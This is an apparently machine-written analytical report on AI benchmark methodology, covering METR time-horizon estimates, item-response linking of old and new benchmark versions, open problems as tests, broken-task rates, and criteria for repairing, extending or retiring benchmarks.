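Here P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The formula is an item response curve with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty.

If an agent has a time horizon of two hours and β is 0.6, its chance of success is 50% on a two-hour task, 35% on a four-hour task and 23% on an eight-hour task. It reaches 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. These task lengths are the time a person would need, and the agent usually takes much less.

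The scale has no upper limit, but any set of tasks can measure only part of it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6 soon reached an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% range as 5.3 to 66 hours and calls the benchmark nearly saturated. METR later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

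The shortage of hard tasks also made METR more dependent on the companies whose models it assesses. In June, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on the model's ability (METR, 2026). Its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview (METR, 2026).

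### METR's November update

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses both time horizons and a capability index, the MCI. Its full title includes the claim that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities are still growing exponentially.

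METR originally estimated a doubling time of about seven months for models from 2019 to 2025, but the summary gives four months as the figure in the original plot. Four months is close to METR's January 2026 estimate of 131 days for models released since 2023.

The update also tests judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but it doesn't say how many there were or what counted as useful. An evaluation could be sound and still not be useful to METR, so this second-hand report is weak evidence of how badly the models did. It is consistent with METR's assessment that Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task.

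*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is more robust because an error that doubles every horizon leaves the ratio between any two unchanged. It could still be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not check.

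*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's time horizons with company data on real research work. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those from Google's. Naam gets the METR figures by converting scores on another index, so errors in the conversion contribute to the gap. It is plausible that METR's horizons are longer, since its tasks are mostly self-contained and have clear success criteria. A time horizon is therefore useful for comparing models on one kind of work but does not reliably predict what they can do in a laboratory.

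### Keeping old and new scores comparable

Benchmark makers can still track progress after an update if they keep some of the old tasks and compare models on those. Suppose they replace 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks with harder ones. Model A, which is no longer available, passed 24 of the 40 shared tasks (60%). The newer Model B passes 34 of the shared tasks (85%) and 16 of the 60 new ones (27%), for a total of 50%.

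B's total may look worse than A's old score, but the shared tasks show that B is better. They also allow an estimate of how A would have done on the new version. In the item response formula, the difference in ability between two models is the difference between their log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), if all tasks in a group are equally difficult and have a discrimination of 1:

θ_B − θ_A = ln(0.85/0.15) − ln(0.60/0.40) ≈ 1.33

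B's log-odds on the new tasks are about −1.01, so A's would be about −2.34. At that level, A would pass 9% of them, or about 5 of the 60 new tasks. A would therefore have scored about 29% on the new version, compared with B's 50%.

The link works only if the shared tasks are unchanged, their answers haven't leaked, and they aren't too easy. If B was trained on the answers, the calculation overstates its progress. If both models pass all 40 tasks, the results give almost no information about the difference between them. Benchmark makers should therefore keep tasks of varying difficulty, including some that no current model passes.

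Testing the same models on two sets of tasks can also link the two sets, even when they have no tasks in common. SciConBench tests the same three models every month alongside the newest ones. If all three do worse on October's questions than on September's, October's are probably harder. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model to put many benchmarks on one scale, and Mang and colleagues adapted this method to put FrontierCS 2's agents and tasks on a common scale. However, a single scale assumes that one ability explains most of the results, and it can hide that a model is strong in software but weak in biology.

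METR's revision of January 2026 is the best-documented example of a link between the old and new versions of a benchmark. According to *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks and added 73. Of the 155 tasks it kept, it changed the definition or human completion time of 53, leaving about 100 unchanged. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models on the new set.

Old models need retesting because new tasks can change their estimates too. On METR's new tasks, the estimated time horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. Opus 4.5's horizon was therefore 91 times as long as GPT-4's, up from 54 times on the old tasks. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because the tasks had changed. METR had also moved to new testing software, but separate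 tests showed that this had a small effect.

Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. METR points out that these margins describe how much an estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. Most of the tasks were the same, so close agreement was expected and doesn't confirm much.

### Unsolved problems as tests

An unsolved problem has no known answer for a model to memorise or look up. Success is also easy to appreciate, and in mathematics a program can check a formal proof. But once someone publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training, so the problem is no longer a fair way to compare them with the model that solved it first.

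Open problems are also bad at separating models that are available at the same time. A company chooses which problems to try and how much computing to use, and it may report only the successes. If two companies' models each solve a different famous problem, there is no shared task on which to compare them. A fair comparison would give both models the same list and the same budget before any solutions appeared. Even then, if one model solved seven of 100 problems and the other solved three different ones, the difference could easily be chance. Under McNemar's test, equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

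In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal objected to the use of famous problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that a solution is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. They also said that the companies' race to solve these problems harms mathematics. Their argument about understanding concerns construct validity, which is whether a score measures the ability it is supposed to measure. On such a benchmark, a proof that teaches mathematicians nothing counts as much as one that opens up a new field. Solved problems are still evidence of ability, but the objection weakens the case for using them to measure how well a model does mathematics.

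A competition for the best known result is easier to reuse, because each record sets a new standard. In the NanoGPT Speedrun, for example, competitors try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Claude Mythos 5.2's strong result on METR's constrained version was one of the main reasons METR (2026) judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a program can check. Later models can learn from the published code of earlier records, so a fair comparison must start both models from the same record and measure how much each improves on it.

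### Difficulty, ambiguity and expert time

If benchmark makers keep only the tasks that models fail, they will also collect broken tasks. Suppose scientists submit 1,000 tasks, of which 50 are broken and impossible to solve. Models solve 90% of the other 950, leaving 95 that are sound but hard. The makers then keep 145 tasks, of which 50, or 34%, are broken, compared with 5% of the submissions. The broken share rises as models improve. If models solved 98% of the sound tasks, only 19 of those would remain, and 72% of the kept tasks would be broken.

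In the audit of physics benchmarks, most of GPT-5.6 Sol's repeated failures on PHYBench came from faults in the grader or the question. Careful review, like that of Terminal-Bench-Science, can remove many faults, but benchmark makers should measure how many are left. They can give a sample of the final tasks to two experts who have not seen the reference answers. If both experts reach the reference answer, or at least accept it as the only reasonable one, the task is hard rather than ambiguous. A task may also be faulty if several models independently give the same answer and it is marked wrong.

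A test of research should include some ambiguity, because scientists have to choose their own methods. The grader should accept every defensible choice, which usually requires an expert to read the work.

If an expert needs a day to grade one project, grading 18 agents on one attempt at each of 60 projects takes 1,080 days, and every new model has to be graded too. ASI-Bench took even more time, 31,000 hours, but that time went into tasks that a program can grade from then on. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that the cost of creating tests rises with each generation of models. Many academics were shocked in 2024 that GPQA had cost about $100,000.

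Shadow evaluations and other expert reviews will therefore stay small, and small tests rarely distinguish the best models. Experts are more useful for confirming that tasks are sound, checking samples of automatic grades and finding failures that automatic grading isn't designed to detect. A benchmark with many automatically graded tasks can then rank the models.

### When to repair, rescore, extend or retire

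When the leading models tie, the cheapest remedies should come first. They also affect whether the expensive ones are necessary.

1. Read the leaders' failed runs and a sample of their successful ones. If independent reviewers confirm faults in the tasks or the grader, repair them, including those that raise scores. Publish the result as a new version and regrade or rerun every model that is still available. Then calculate the paired margins again, because the repairs may have broken the tie or shown that an earlier lead was false.
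2. If the models still tie, check whether the saved runs contain more information than the score uses. Rescore them if each run has a measurable result, such as a running time, or identifiable steps that deserve partial credit. Choose the new rule before seeing which model it favours, and test whether it separates models on tasks that played no part in choosing it.
3. If scores are well below the ceiling, estimate how many more tasks of the same kind would separate the leaders. For a small gap g between models that disagree on a share d of the tasks, the number needed is about d × (1.96/g)². With disagreement on 20% of tasks and a gap of 5 points, that is about 310 tasks, or about 630 for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Extend the benchmark if the answer is worth that cost. If it isn't, report a tie and let users choose by price or reliability.
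4. If the leaders are near the ceiling, extend the benchmark with harder tasks. Withdrawing guidance is a good choice when the existing projects are sound, and beating a published result works where there is something to measure. Aim for tasks that the leaders pass about half the time. Keep some old tasks unchanged, and run several older models on the new ones.
5. Retire the benchmark from ranking if its answers have leaked and nobody can replace them, if its faults would cost more to fix than new tasks, or if it tests a skill in which users no longer need to tell the best models apart. Publish the final results for every task so that others can link a successor to them. Even then, a sound benchmark can still compare costs and scaffolds, and show whether an update has made an agent worse.
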